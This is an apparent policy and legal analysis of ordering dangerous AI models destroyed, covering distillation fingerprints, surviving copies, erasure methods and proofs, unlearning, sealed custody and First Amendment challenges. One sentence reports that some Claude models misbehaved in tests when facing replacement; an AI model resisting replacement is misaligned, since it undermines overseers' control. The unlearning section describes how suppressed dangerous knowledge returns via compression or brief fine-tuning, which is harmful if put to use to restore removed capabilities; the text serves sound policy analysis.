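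A test can detect whether one model was trained on another's answers, but the original model's developer has to prepare for it. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a method in which the developer adds a hidden statistical mark to its model's answers. A model trained on those answers picks up traces of the mark. The tester checks a suspect model for these traces and computes a p-value, the probability that a model with no such training would score as highly by chance. In 200 simulated cases using school mathematics problems, half with marked training data and half without, the rate of false alarms stayed within the limit that the p-value set.

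This method is better than a similarity score with a threshold chosen by trial, because an official can decide in advance how many false alarms to accept. However, the experiments had only 100 unmarked cases, too few to check a false-alarm rate as low as one in a thousand, so confidence at that level depends on the mathematical proof. Even at that rate, screening all 3 million public models on Hugging Face would produce 3,000 false accusations. The method also cannot help with answers that people collected before the developer began marking them.

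Proving that a model learned from another's answers still doesn't establish that it is a copy. The argument for treating it as one is that an authority destroys a dangerous model because of what it can do, and a company that has distilled that ability into new weights has preserved it. If the rule ignored distillation, a developer could train a replacement in a few weeks and then comply with the order by erasing the original.

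Answers from popular models are now all over the internet, and almost any new language model has learned from some of them. If that were enough to make a model count as a copy, one destruction order could reach most of the industry. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, also transfers abilities unevenly. A model trained on another's answers about French grammar will not have learned the original's knowledge of viruses.

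The second argument is stronger in most cases. An authority should treat a distilled model as a new one and test whether it has the dangerous ability. If it does, that is reason for a separate order, whichever model it was distilled from. The authority should make an exception when a developer distils a model after learning that an order is likely, because the developer is trying to keep what it has to give up. The authority could then rely on the company's emails and training records and would hardly need a fingerprint. The reasoning is different for orders against unlawfully obtained data, since a distilled model may preserve the benefit of the violation even if it is harmless.

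### How many copies would survive an order

The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, on 4 September 2026. It solved 69 per cent of the tasks in a software engineering test, while Fable 5 solved 70 per cent, according to 凤凰网. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* recorded 410,100 downloads soon after the release. If only one download in forty gave the full weights to a separate holder, about 10,000 people and organisations had them.

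Suppose an authority could identify and reach all 10,000, and that each would erase its copy with a probability of 0.99. This is generous, since some holders would live in countries that opposed the order. The expected number of surviving copies is:

10,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 100

If the holders decide independently, the probability that no copy survives is 0.99 multiplied by itself 10,000 times:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴

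That is about 2 in 10⁴⁴, which for practical purposes is zero. The number of holders makes nearly all the difference.

| Holders | Expected surviving copies | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 69 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2 in 10⁴⁴ |

The row with three holders roughly describes a developer that offers its model only as a hosted service and uses two cloud companies. An authority could reasonably expect to succeed in that case if each company found all its backups and checkpoints. Better enforcement would make little difference in the last row, which has 10,000 holders. If each holder complied with a probability of 0.999, about ten copies would probably still survive. For an even chance that none survived, each holder's probability of failing to comply could be no more than about 1 in 14,000.

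Real holders do not decide independently. Thousands might refuse together if a well-known lawyer announced that the order was invalid, or give in together if a court upheld it. This makes complete success less improbable than the formula implies, but it does not reduce the expected number of surviving copies. The people the authority is most worried about will also be overrepresented among the holders who refuse, any of whom can make another copy in 13 minutes.

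### What a surviving copy needs to run

Defenders of destruction orders can reply that a stored model harms nobody until someone runs it, and that running a large one takes expensive hardware. On this view, an order succeeds if it ends most use of a model, even if a few copies survive. The strength of this reply depends on the model's size. The figures below assume 4 bits per weight and one user at a time.

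| Parameters | Size of the weights | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 gigabytes | An ordinary laptop |
| 30 billion | 15 gigabytes | A gaming computer with a 24-gigabyte graphics card |
| 400 billion | 200 gigabytes | An expensive desktop with 256 gigabytes of fast memory |
| 1 trillion | 500 gigabytes | A server with eight 80-gigabyte AI chips |
| 2.8 trillion | 1.4 terabytes | Three such servers |

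The reply fails for the first two sizes because millions of people own suitable machines. Hugging Face (2026) added a filter in June that shows which models will fit a particular chip, so owners don't need to work this out themselves. At 400 billion parameters, the cost excludes casual users but not small businesses or serious hobbyists.

The hardware to run a model with about a trillion parameters or more costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy, but anyone can rent it. At the earlier assumed price of $2 a chip-hour, the eight-chip server costs $16 an hour, and the three servers for the largest model cost $48 an hour. A criminal who wanted a day's help with one attack could afford either. High hardware prices would therefore stop such a person only if cloud companies checked what their customers run. Those checks would require the same fingerprints and would raise privacy problems.

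Some large models also need less hardware than their size suggests. Lambert and Brand list DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese open-weight model, as having 671 billion parameters, of which it uses only 37 billion for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, a computer has to read about 18.5 gigabytes of weights to produce a token, instead of all 336. A server with no AI chips, whose ordinary memory supplies 400 gigabytes a second, could produce at most about 21 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. A model of the same size that used all its parameters would produce about one token a second on the same server.

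The reply is much stronger for mass use. A public service running on 10,000 chips would cost about $175 million a year at the same price. A company spending that much needs paying customers, contracts and a data centre, all of which officials can find. An order could close such a service even if copies of the model survived elsewhere. Closing the service achieves less if the model is small, because users can run it themselves.

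The largest models are the hardest to run and tend to have the fewest copies. According to 华尔街见闻, models with more than 100 billion parameters account for 1 per cent of all downloads from Hugging Face, while those with under 1 billion account for 83 per cent. Many of the small ones are tools for search or classification that no authority would want to destroy. But even among the language models that Lambert and Brand track, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75 per cent of downloads.

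An authority that acts against a trillion-parameter model soon after release may therefore be able to keep it out of general use for a few years. After that, cheaper chips will let more people run the surviving copies, and someone may have distilled the dangerous ability into a model that can run on a gaming computer.

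## Carrying out a destruction order and proving it was done

When officials serve a destruction order, the developer has to stop all transfers of the model, list its copies, erase them and prove it has done so. The officials close the case when they accept the proof, but most people who have downloaded an open-weight model will never receive the order.

### Whom an order binds

Under US federal court rules, an injunction binds the parties to the case, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone else who has notice of it and acts in concert with them. If one of the developer's engineers hid a copy at home, that engineer would therefore be in contempt of court. A cloud company that stores the developer's files is probably bound once it has notice, but officials would do better to name it in the order. The cloud company can delete a storage volume without the developer's help,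 even if it cannot read the contents.

A bank that bought a copy of the weights last year doesn't act in concert with the developer just by keeping the file, so officials would need a separate order against the bank. The Rite Aid order shows a weaker alternative, in which the developer must tell each customer to delete the model and must pass their replies on to officials.

Destruction is even harder to enforce against private holders, because a court cannot issue an injunction against everyone who might have a copy. A legislature would have to make possession unlawful, as the Sanders–Casar bill would for some models. The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act instead exempts anyone who operates a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes, so a university could keep running a model that every company had shut down.

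An American authority has even less power over holders abroad, which is a serious limit now that the best open-weight models are Chinese. If it ordered Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, to erase the model's weights, a Chinese court would be very unlikely to enforce the order. The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security investigate outside the United States only "consistent with applicable law", which would give American inspectors no right to enter a data centre in Beijing.

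Courts sometimes try to enforce their orders abroad through companies that operate in many countries. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that made Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Five months later, a federal court in California barred enforcement of that order in the United States. A cloud company with data centres in several countries could face the same conflict if one government ordered it to erase a model and another ordered it to keep the model available.

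American officials could still order American hosts to remove GLM-5.3, American cloud companies to stop running it and American businesses to erase it. These orders would do very little to stop a foreign group from using the model in an attack, and they would take it away from the people defending against that group. The Chinese government could easily give Z.ai orders, so an agreement between the two governments would do far more than an American order if both considered the model dangerous.

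### Taking a model off public sites

A host can remove a model's page within minutes and check new uploads against the hashes of the files it removed. Unlike the developer, it can also send the order to every account that downloaded the files while logged in. This would notify those holders but would not make them comply.

After a model is removed from a hosting site, other users often upload it again. In August 2024 the American company Runway deleted the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its page on Hugging Face. This broke programs that fetched the files from there, but users soon posted a copy elsewhere on the site. No authority had ordered the deletion, so Hugging Face had no reason to block the copy. An order to a host should cover later uploads as well as the original page.

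Removing models from one site can also lead users to move them to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for image models, banned models made to imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had saved many of these models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. An authority would have to serve its order on all the main hosts at the same time, because a few hours' warning is enough for volunteers to copy everything.

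Takedown can still reduce casual use, because many people will choose a different model if the page is gone.

### How many owners comply

No government appears to have ordered the public to give up a downloaded model. The closest evidence comes from firearms laws, under which authorities have asked many private owners to surrender or register things they bought legally.

| Scheme | What owners had to do | Estimated number | Number surrendered or registered | Share |
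|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996–97 | Surrender for payment | Roughly 0.8 to 1.6 million | 643,726 | 40% to 80% |
| New Zealand, 2019: all newly banned guns | Surrender for payment, or modify | 54,910 to 240,000 | 61,332 | 26% or more |
| New Zealand, 2019: guns already on police records | Surrender for payment, or apply to keep | 15,037 | 14,220, including cases in progress | 95% |
| US bump stocks, 2019 | Surrender or destroy, without payment | 280,000 to 520,000 | 582 to the federal firearms agency | 0.1% to 0.2%, not counting those destroyed privately |
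| New York rifles and other assault weapons, 2013–14 | Register and keep | Up to 1 million | 44,485 | 4% or more |
| Canada, 2026 | Declare for payment | 136,000 budgeted for | Over 67,000 | About half |

Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996. The government bought the guns back at market value, about A$500 each. Reuter and Mouzos (2003), in *Australia*, estimate that the scheme removed about a fifth of all guns in the country. Nobody knew how many banned guns there were, so estimates of the share surrendered range from 40 to 80 per cent.

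Victoria had better records than Australia as a whole, with 220,000 newly banned guns on its register. Owners there handed in about 210,000 banned guns, but a fifth of these had never been registered. The remaining 168,000 or so were 76 per cent of the guns on the register, slightly more than the 70 per cent that Reuter and Mouzos give. The 42,000 unregistered guns are also encouraging, because payment and an amnesty brought in weapons that the police could not have traced.

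New Zealand's gun buy-back shows the value of a register most clearly. Before 2019 the police licensed gun owners but kept no general record of their guns. As a result, the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020) could not determine how well the public had complied. The 61,332 guns that owners surrendered or modified might have been nearly all of the banned guns or only a quarter of them. But the police had records of military-style semi-automatics and could account for 95 per cent of those. They telephoned the licence holders and followed up the 817 guns still missing. New York's register of AI developers has the same weakness as New Zealand's old system, because it lists developers but not their models.

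Bump stocks are attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The US government banned them from March 2019 without compensation, and owners who kept one risked ten years in prison. The Washington Times (2019) obtained federal records showing that owners had surrendered 582 bump stocks to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) by 4 April.

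That figure makes compliance look worse than it was. It leaves out the largest supplier, which turned in some 60,000 bump stocks for destruction, according to PBS's *Bump stocks are turned in or destroyed as ban takes effect*. Owners could also destroy a bump stock at home or give it to the local police, and The Trace reports that ATF did not require them to tell anyone. The real compliance rate is therefore unknown, and officials would have the same problem with a law that required people to delete a model but not to report the deletion.

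New York's SAFE Act required much less, since owners could keep their assault weapons if they registered them with the state police by April 2014. The Trace's *Why the Low Turnout for New York's Assault Weapons Registry* (2015) reports that 23,847 people registered 44,485 weapons, while a gun-industry association estimated that New Yorkers owned as many as a million. The association opposes such laws and has a reason to choose a high figure, but even if the true number was 200,000, fewer than a quarter were registered. California had a similar result in 1990, when owners registered about 7,000 of an estimated 300,000 weapons.

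GBH's *Flouting the Law, Some New Yorkers Won't Register Guns* (2015) reports that some New Yorkers refused to register their guns because they thought registration would lead to confiscation. One owner said he didn't pay attention to the requirement. Both reactions are likely if a government asks people who downloaded a model to register. The fear of confiscation would be better founded if the same statute gave officials the power to have models destroyed.

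Early figures from Canada's recent firearms compensation scheme count the guns that owners declared, which may differ from the number they surrendered. According to the Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026), 37,869 people declared more than 67,000 banned firearms by the end of March. The government had set aside money for 136,000, according to paNOW's *Feds say more than 51,000 firearms reported as compensation program nears close* (2026). PolySeSouvient's *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026), an assessment by a gun-control group, puts about 8,600 of the declared weapons in Alberta and Saskatchewan, where provincial laws kept the scheme from operating. The federal government has not published the final number it collected. According to its *Firearms compensation program for businesses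 closes* (2026), it has also extended its amnesty while the Supreme Court of Canada considers the ban, so owners who wait may never have to surrender their guns.

### Where the comparison with guns fails

Paying people to surrender copies of a model works badly because, unlike someone who hands in a rifle, they may have kept a copy. If a government offered $500 a copy, one holder could make a hundred copies before applying, and people who had never wanted the model would download it to claim the money. A government could pay once per person for a copy that predated the announcement, but it would have only the person's promise that they had kept no other copies.

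Destroying only some copies of a model also achieves less than destroying only some guns. If Australia removed 60 per cent of its banned rifles, criminals had fewer to steal or buy, whereas anyone with one surviving copy of a model can make more for everyone who wants it.

Compliance among casual holders could be higher for models than for guns, particularly if deletion takes one click. Many gun owners have paid a lot for their guns, inherited them or use them every week, while someone who downloaded a free model and has since moved to a better one loses nothing by deleting it. Compliance will probably be lower than for guns among people who object to the law on principle, because a file is so easy to hide. On this evidence, the 99 per cent compliance assumed in the earlier survival calculation looks very optimistic for scattered private holders.

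### Erasing the files

Ordinary deletion marks a file's space on the drive as free and erases the record of where the file was. The contents stay there until other data overwrites them, so a technician with common recovery software can often get them back.

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the US government's main guidance on erasing data from storage media. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued it in September 2025 as the second revision of Special Publication 800-88. The July draft distinguishes three levels of erasure. Clearing a drive protects against simple recovery through its normal connection. Purging it also defeats advanced laboratory methods but may leave the drive usable. Destroying it defeats those methods too and makes the drive useless for storage. According to NIST, the final revision refers readers to a standard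 from the engineering association IEEE, or to specifications from the National Security Agency, for most technical details.

| Method | How it works | Level | Main weakness for model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Software writes meaningless data over every location it can reach | Clear | Cannot reach all the storage on a flash drive |
| Built-in erase command | The drive erases all its own storage, including hidden areas | Purge | Depends on the manufacturer having built the command correctly |
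| Destroying the key | The holder erases the key to encrypted weights and leaves the scrambled data in place | Purge | Fails if anyone has another copy of the key |
| Destroying the drive | Workers melt, burn or otherwise break up the drive | Destroy | Impossible for a customer of a cloud company, who has no access to the drive |

Overwriting worked well on older magnetic drives, and some organisations repeated it up to 39 times. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against repeated passes because they add very little protection. Overwriting is less reliable on the flash drives that data centres now use, because these drives spread data around to avoid wearing out any one part and keep spare space that ordinary software cannot reach. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of storage, of which the user can reach only 900. The other 124 gigabytes could still hold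 fragments of the weights after the user had overwritten everything else.

A model can still work after pruning removes some of its weights, so a holder who recovered most of a deleted model file might be able to repair the model with further training. An authority should therefore require at least a purge for a dangerous model.

Destroying the encryption key is the fastest method. It usually takes a fraction of a second, while overwriting an 8-terabyte drive at 2 gigabytes a second takes over an hour. The encrypted weights remain, but a common type of key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many for anyone to try. For weights in a cloud account, this may be the only practical method, because the cloud company's software hides which physical drives hold the data.

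Destroying the encryption key works only if the holder encrypted the weights before storing them. If someone turned encryption on later, unencrypted traces may remain. It also fails if a backup of the key exists, and companies routinely back up keys because losing one would make their data unreadable. Queensland made a comparable mistake with guns in the 1990s, when it let owners take "inoperable" weapons off its register. Two dealers sold a substantial number of these, and people reassembled them in other states. Officials who accept the destruction of a key need to know where every copy of it was.

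Physical destruction can also be inadequate, since drilling a hole through a drive or bending it can leave parts that a laboratory could read. Melting or burning a drive is safer than shredding it, because modern drives pack data so densely that even shredded pieces may be readable. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore recommend shredding or crushing only for the least sensitive data.

Destroying hardware is also wasteful if it holds other customers' data, so a cloud company might want to erase only the model's files. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer erasing the whole device where possible, because data may have spread to areas that a partial erasure misses. If each customer's data is encrypted with its own key, the company can avoid most of this problem by destroying only the developer's key.

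### What counts as proof

The easiest proof to obtain is a sworn statement of the kind the FTC has required in its deletion orders. An order should require statements from the engineers who managed the storage as well as from an executive, because the executive may unknowingly repeat someone else's mistake.

NIST's guidance recommends a certificate for each device. The certificate lists the device's manufacturer, model and serial number, the method and tool used, how the result was checked, and the name and signature of the person who checked it. A service running on 10,000 chips has about 1,250 eight-chip servers. If each server has four drives, the developer would need 5,000 certificates, but software can fill in most of each certificate when a worker scans the drive's barcode.

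Chandramouli and Hibbard point out the limit of such certificates. If an organisation loses track of its drives before erasure, the records "will only show that specific media was sanitized", not whether any drive was missed. The authority should therefore compare the certificates with purchase records, the cloud company's list of storage volumes and the custody record, and ask about every drive or copy that appears in one but not another. New Zealand's police did something similar with guns. They tagged each one on arrival, crushed it in a press and later reconciled the number collected with the number destroyed.

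Inspectors can also examine a sample of drives, which works better against carelessness than against concealment. Suppose a company has 100,000 drives and inspectors choose 5,000 at random. If the company's procedure failed on 50 drives, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent

If someone has deliberately left the model on a single drive, inspectors have only a 5 per cent chance of finding that copy. To raise the chance to 95 per cent, they would need to examine 95,000 drives.

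Inspectors can also check access and deletion logs. The developer could alter its own logs, so a cloud company's separate record is better evidence. A developer's log is also better evidence if the developer filed its hashes with the authority before the order.

Cryptographers have devised a stronger test for a single device. Perito and Tsudik described the idea in 2010 for small devices such as sensors. Applied to a drive, it would work like this:

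1. The inspector sends enough random data to fill the drive completely.
2. The drive stores all of it, which leaves no room for anything else.
3. The inspector sends a new random number, and the device computes a short code from that number and everything on the drive.
4. The inspector does the same calculation and compares the two codes.

Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that secretly kept 400 gigabytes of weights would have to discard the same amount of random data and could not then compute the right code. The test proves that the drive no longer holds the weights, and the inspector does not have to trust the owner's software. Testing an 8-terabyte drive would take a little over two hours, for one pass to write the data and another to read it.

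The proof works only if the device has no connection to another computer, which could store the missing data for it, and the inspector knows the drive's true capacity. In NIST's example, a dishonest owner who had modified the drive's internal software could hide weights in the 124 gigabytes that the test doesn't fill. At 4 bits per weight, that is enough space for a model with 248 billion parameters.

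No test of a device can rule out a copy elsewhere, so the authority will have to judge whether the search was good enough. When it closes a case, it should state that the holder has erased every copy that a reasonable search could find, and it should keep the power to reopen the case if the model reappears. Heavy penalties for undeclared copies and rewards for employees who report them would help for years after the inspectors leave, because using a hidden model normally requires several people to keep the secret.

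### Training the model again

A developer that has erased the weights but kept the data and code can repeat the training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has published unusually detailed costs, reported that the final training run for its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, it put the cost of turning V3 into R1, its reasoning model, at another $294,000, for a total of about $5.9 million.

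The largest American models cost far more. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had spent about $490 million to train Grok 4. Destroying a model that expensive would be a heavy loss, although a company that raises tens of billions of dollars could afford to start again.

Repeating the work is cheaper than doing it the first time. DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 excludes earlier research and experiments, and a developer that already knows which methods worked doesn't have to pay for those again. Better algorithms reduce the cost further. If it halves every year, as assumed earlier, matching the $40 million model would cost $10 million after two years.

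An order aimed at a dangerous ability therefore has to forbid training a replacement, and the authority has to monitor the developer's large training runs. The authority could also order the developer to erase the data and code. That would slow the developer down, but it could collect much of the data again from public websites, and its engineers would remember how they built the model. They could also take what they know to another company, which the order does not bind.

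### Removing part of what a model knows

In machine unlearning, the developer usually trains the model to do badly on a chosen subject, such as growing dangerous viruses, while checking that it keeps its other abilities. This costs much less than retraining, and customers could keep using the model. But the knowledge may remain in the model even after it stops appearing in the model's answers.

Two studies from 2025 show how easily the knowledge can return. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues tested models that were supposed to have forgotten certain texts. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve general usefulness, the models kept 21 per cent of that knowledge on average, and 83 per cent after ordinary compression to 4 bits per weight. The unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding them often restored the old values.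 In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues reversed leading unlearning methods with at most 16 steps of further training.

Removing the dangerous material before training gives much better results. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters without documents about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, and their other abilities did not suffer. However, they could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it in the prompt. Using this method on an existing model also means paying for a complete new training run.

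*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) offers a compromise. Lee and colleagues first applied unlearning to a model, then trained a partly randomised copy to imitate it. The copy learned the behaviour the first model still displayed, but little of the knowledge that unlearning had suppressed without removing. In experiments on small models, the method was about as robust as retraining on filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent as much computing. For the $40 million model, that would save between $8 million and $16 million. The method would need testing on much larger models before an authority relied on it.

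Unlearning that takes little compute is therefore a reasonable remedy for a hosted model if the developer keeps the weights secure and does not let customers fine-tune them. It is a poor remedy for an open-weight model, because anyone may be able to recover what was removed by compressing or retraining the new version, and people with the old version still have it.

### Sealed custody or erasure

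Instead of having a dangerous model erased entirely, an authority could order the developer to encrypt one copy, erase all the others and give up the key. A standard technique called secret sharing can divide the key into, for example, five parts, any three of which are enough to reconstruct it. A court, a regulator, the developer and two independent laboratories could hold one part each. Nobody could use the model unless three of them agreed, and the holders could make it permanently unrecoverable at any time by destroying three parts. This works only if nobody has kept another copy of the key or its parts.

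Investigators have the most immediate need for a preserved copy. If a model has attacked another company's computers, they will want to run it under controlled conditions to find out why. The developer may need the copy to defend itself in court. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve the weights for reasons like these. Safety researchers could also use a sealed model to check whether a new test would have detected the danger earlier.

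Custody also lets an authority correct its mistakes. In June 2024 the US Supreme Court held that ATF had no power to ban bump stocks under the law it had relied on. Owners who had melted theirs down five years earlier could not get them back. Most of them lost little, because a bump stock is cheap and replaceable. But a model may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a court could easily take more than a year to decide that an order against it was invalid.

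Some developers want to keep old models. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to keep past models available for research, was concerned about the models' possible welfare, and cited a safety concern because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. A voluntary promise like this would not override a destruction order, but sealed custody would let the company keep most of its promise.

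The main argument for erasure is that somebody may steal whatever the authority preserves. Even a small annual risk adds up. If the chance of theft is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one theft in 20 years is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

An encrypted copy without its key is useless to a thief, so this figure should be much lower if the custodians are careful and independent of one another. It could be higher if they all use the same security software or contractor.

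Besides the risk of theft, the custodians could decide to use the model themselves. A later government might replace the regulator, put pressure on the laboratories and unseal a hacking model for its own intelligence service. It could do this lawfully if the statute let officials release the model for "national security" without defining the term. Dividing the key among five institutions makes this harder, but a determined government may eventually control three of them.

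How long these dangers last depends on why the authority wanted the model destroyed. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws will probably be ordinary within a few years, once newer models have found the same flaws and companies have fixed them. Keeping it sealed until then carries little risk. A pathogen design could remain dangerous for decades, because populations cannot update their immune systems the way companies update software. The case for early erasure is therefore much stronger for a model that can produce such designs, particularly if researchers can study the failure from the model's records. It is also stronger for models that can reveal people's private data, since those people gain nothing from a sealed copy and could be hurt by a leak.

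Most other models should be held in sealed custody for a limited time before destruction. The developer would erase its other copies at once, and the sealed copy would remain until the appeals and any criminal investigation had ended. The custodians would then destroy their parts of the key unless a court found a specific reason to keep them. Storing the copy would cost almost nothing, but guarding the key would cost much more.

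## Objections from free speech, search and self-incrimination

Anyone ordered to register or destroy a model can challenge the order in court. In the United States, they can rely on the First Amendment, which protects speech, the Fourth, which limits searches, and the Fifth, which lets people refuse to incriminate themselves. No American authority appears to have ordered a company to destroy a frontier model for being dangerous, so lawyers have to argue from cases about encryption programs, printable guns, hotels and hand grenades.

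### Whether weights are speech

A developer that wants to keep or publish a model could argue as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects the publication of information, including computer code that people use to share ideas.
2. Weights are information, and researchers publish them so that others can study them and build on them.
3. An order to erase weights, or a ban on publishing them, stops that exchange.
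4. The government must therefore justify the order under the demanding tests that courts apply to censorship.

The first premise comes from disputes over encryption. In the 1990s the State Department used export rules to stop Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, from publishing an encryption program and a paper about it. In *Bernstein*, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that his source code was speech because cryptographers use code much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the court could rule again, so the opinion has no legal force.

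Other courts still followed its reasoning, as Rozenshtein explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming, but added that judges should still consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. A regulator would rely on *Corley*, since most destruction orders would also target what a model can do.

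The litigation over printable guns has not settled whether such files are speech. In 2013 the State Department told the company Defense Distributed to take down files for making a plastic pistol. The Fifth Circuit refused in 2016 to suspend the government's rules while the company sued, largely because nobody could undo the publication of the files. The court did not decide whether they were speech, although a dissenting judge argued that they were. The State Department settled in 2018, several states sued to keep the files offline, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that courts could not review the change in the federal rules. The Commerce Department now requires a licence to post a file that is ready to load into a printer or machine tool to make a gun.

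Rozenshtein rejects the second premise for a similar reason. People use source code to explain ideas to one another, but weights mainly control what a machine does. An engineer can read a short program and see how it works, but can't make sense of billions of weights without running the model or analysing it by computer. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech.

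Numbers that nobody can read can still carry protected expression. A ban on distributing a protest song as a digital file, for example, would plainly restrict speech. Model weights differ from a song file in that no person chose most of what the model will write, whereas a musician chose what the file would play. An essay in Lawfare argues that rules aimed at language models need the strictest review because the models derive from a body of human speech. But the books and web pages remain available after a developer erases the weights, which weakens that argument.

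*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) offers a better reply to the point that nobody wrote the weights. Anthropic's employees write a constitution describing the values they want Claude to have, and train the model to follow it. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court treated custom wedding websites as pure speech even though a business sold them. Özden, who criticizes that ruling, connects it to Anthropic's training method. The comparison would help a developer if officials ordered it to change a model's values. It would help much less against an order to destroy a model that can break into computers, since the developer could still publish its constitution and train another model on it.

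Rozenshtein accepts that users might have a separate claim if a limit on sharing weights stopped them from using a model, as they would if the government banned the sale of a video game. He thinks this seldom matters because most people use models over a network and don't need the weights. That answer applies to a ban on publishing weights but not to an order to destroy them, because nobody can use a hosted model after its developer has erased it.

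The users' claim depends partly on whether a model's answers are speech. According to Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, a federal judge in Florida said in 2025 that she was "not prepared" to hold that they were, and the case settled. Lyons thinks many answers are protected, and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the judge's reasoning is contrary to law and logic. Salib (2024) argues that the answers are not protected speech, because an AI system has no constitutional rights and neither its developer nor its user is communicating through its output. His argument is persuasive about the developer, which has not seen the answer, but less so about the person who asked for it, because the First Amendment also protects readers.

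The government's reason for ordering a model destroyed will probably matter more than whether the weights count as speech. If officials order a model destroyed because it attacks other companies' computers, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny even if it treats the weights as speech. That test requires an important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas and a restriction no broader than necessary. If officials order the model destroyed because they dislike its answers about an election, the court would apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling aim and the narrowest effective means, and the government would almost certainly lose.

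A model that explains how to make a pathogen is a harder case, because the danger comes from its words. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court reviewed a ban on training terrorist groups as a restriction on the content of speech, and upheld it. The government could therefore win, but it would have to explain why a filter or sealed custody would not be enough.

### Why a licence is more exposed than a filing

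American courts presume that prior restraints, which stop publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, are invalid. They let an official suppress something before the public can see it and judge whether the official was right. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

Courts have made exceptions for weapons. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. A judge might likewise stop a developer from releasing the weights of a model that could design a pathogen, but the order would become pointless once someone else released a comparable model.

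If weights are speech, any licensing system for publishing them must meet the conditions that the Supreme Court set for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor must decide within a short, fixed time and must go to court to keep a film off the screen. The court must then rule promptly. In 1988 the Court rejected a city's permit system for newspaper racks because it let the mayor refuse a permit for almost any reason.

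The American licensing proposals would have trouble meeting these conditions. The Romney bill's reviews could take too long, and the Center for AI Policy's scoring system would leave officials too much discretion. That system would also favour applicants who gave access only to other permit holders, which, as thezvi recognises, developers who publish their models openly can hardly do. A legislature could protect a licensing law by giving officials 30 days to object and making them prove their case to a judge. These limits would improve the law even if weights turn out not to be speech.

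A duty to file facts does not stop a developer from publishing. New York's RAISE Act forbids a developer to deploy a frontier model without a current filing, but it does not expressly allow officials to reject a complete filing because they dislike the model. If it did, courts would probably treat registration as a licence.

Destroying weights that a company already holds is not always a prior restraint. *Alexander v. United States* (1993) concerned a seller of sexually explicit material who was convicted of racketeering and ordered to forfeit his stock, which the government destroyed. The Supreme Court held that the forfeiture punished past crimes and was not a prior restraint, because he could still sell other material. The timing of a seizure matters too. In 1964 the Court overturned an order to destroy 1,715 paperback books in Kansas because officials had seized them before the seller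 could argue that they were lawful. An authority could suspend a model quickly, but it should give the developer a hearing before erasing anything.

### Duties to disclose

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. A developer could argue that a registration form compels speech, that courts presume compelled speech is unconstitutional, and that the register is therefore invalid unless it passes strict scrutiny.

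The best answer to the free speech objection is in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug makers to report the costs, profits and reasons behind large price rises to a state agency, which publishes most of the information. The court upheld the duty to report as a regulation of commercial speech, which receives less protection than other speech. It pointed out that people must also give the government information in tax returns, company accounts and accident reports. Judge Carlos Bea disagreed about several items, including the reasons for a price rise, but accepted that the state could require companies to report facts such as prices and sales revenue.

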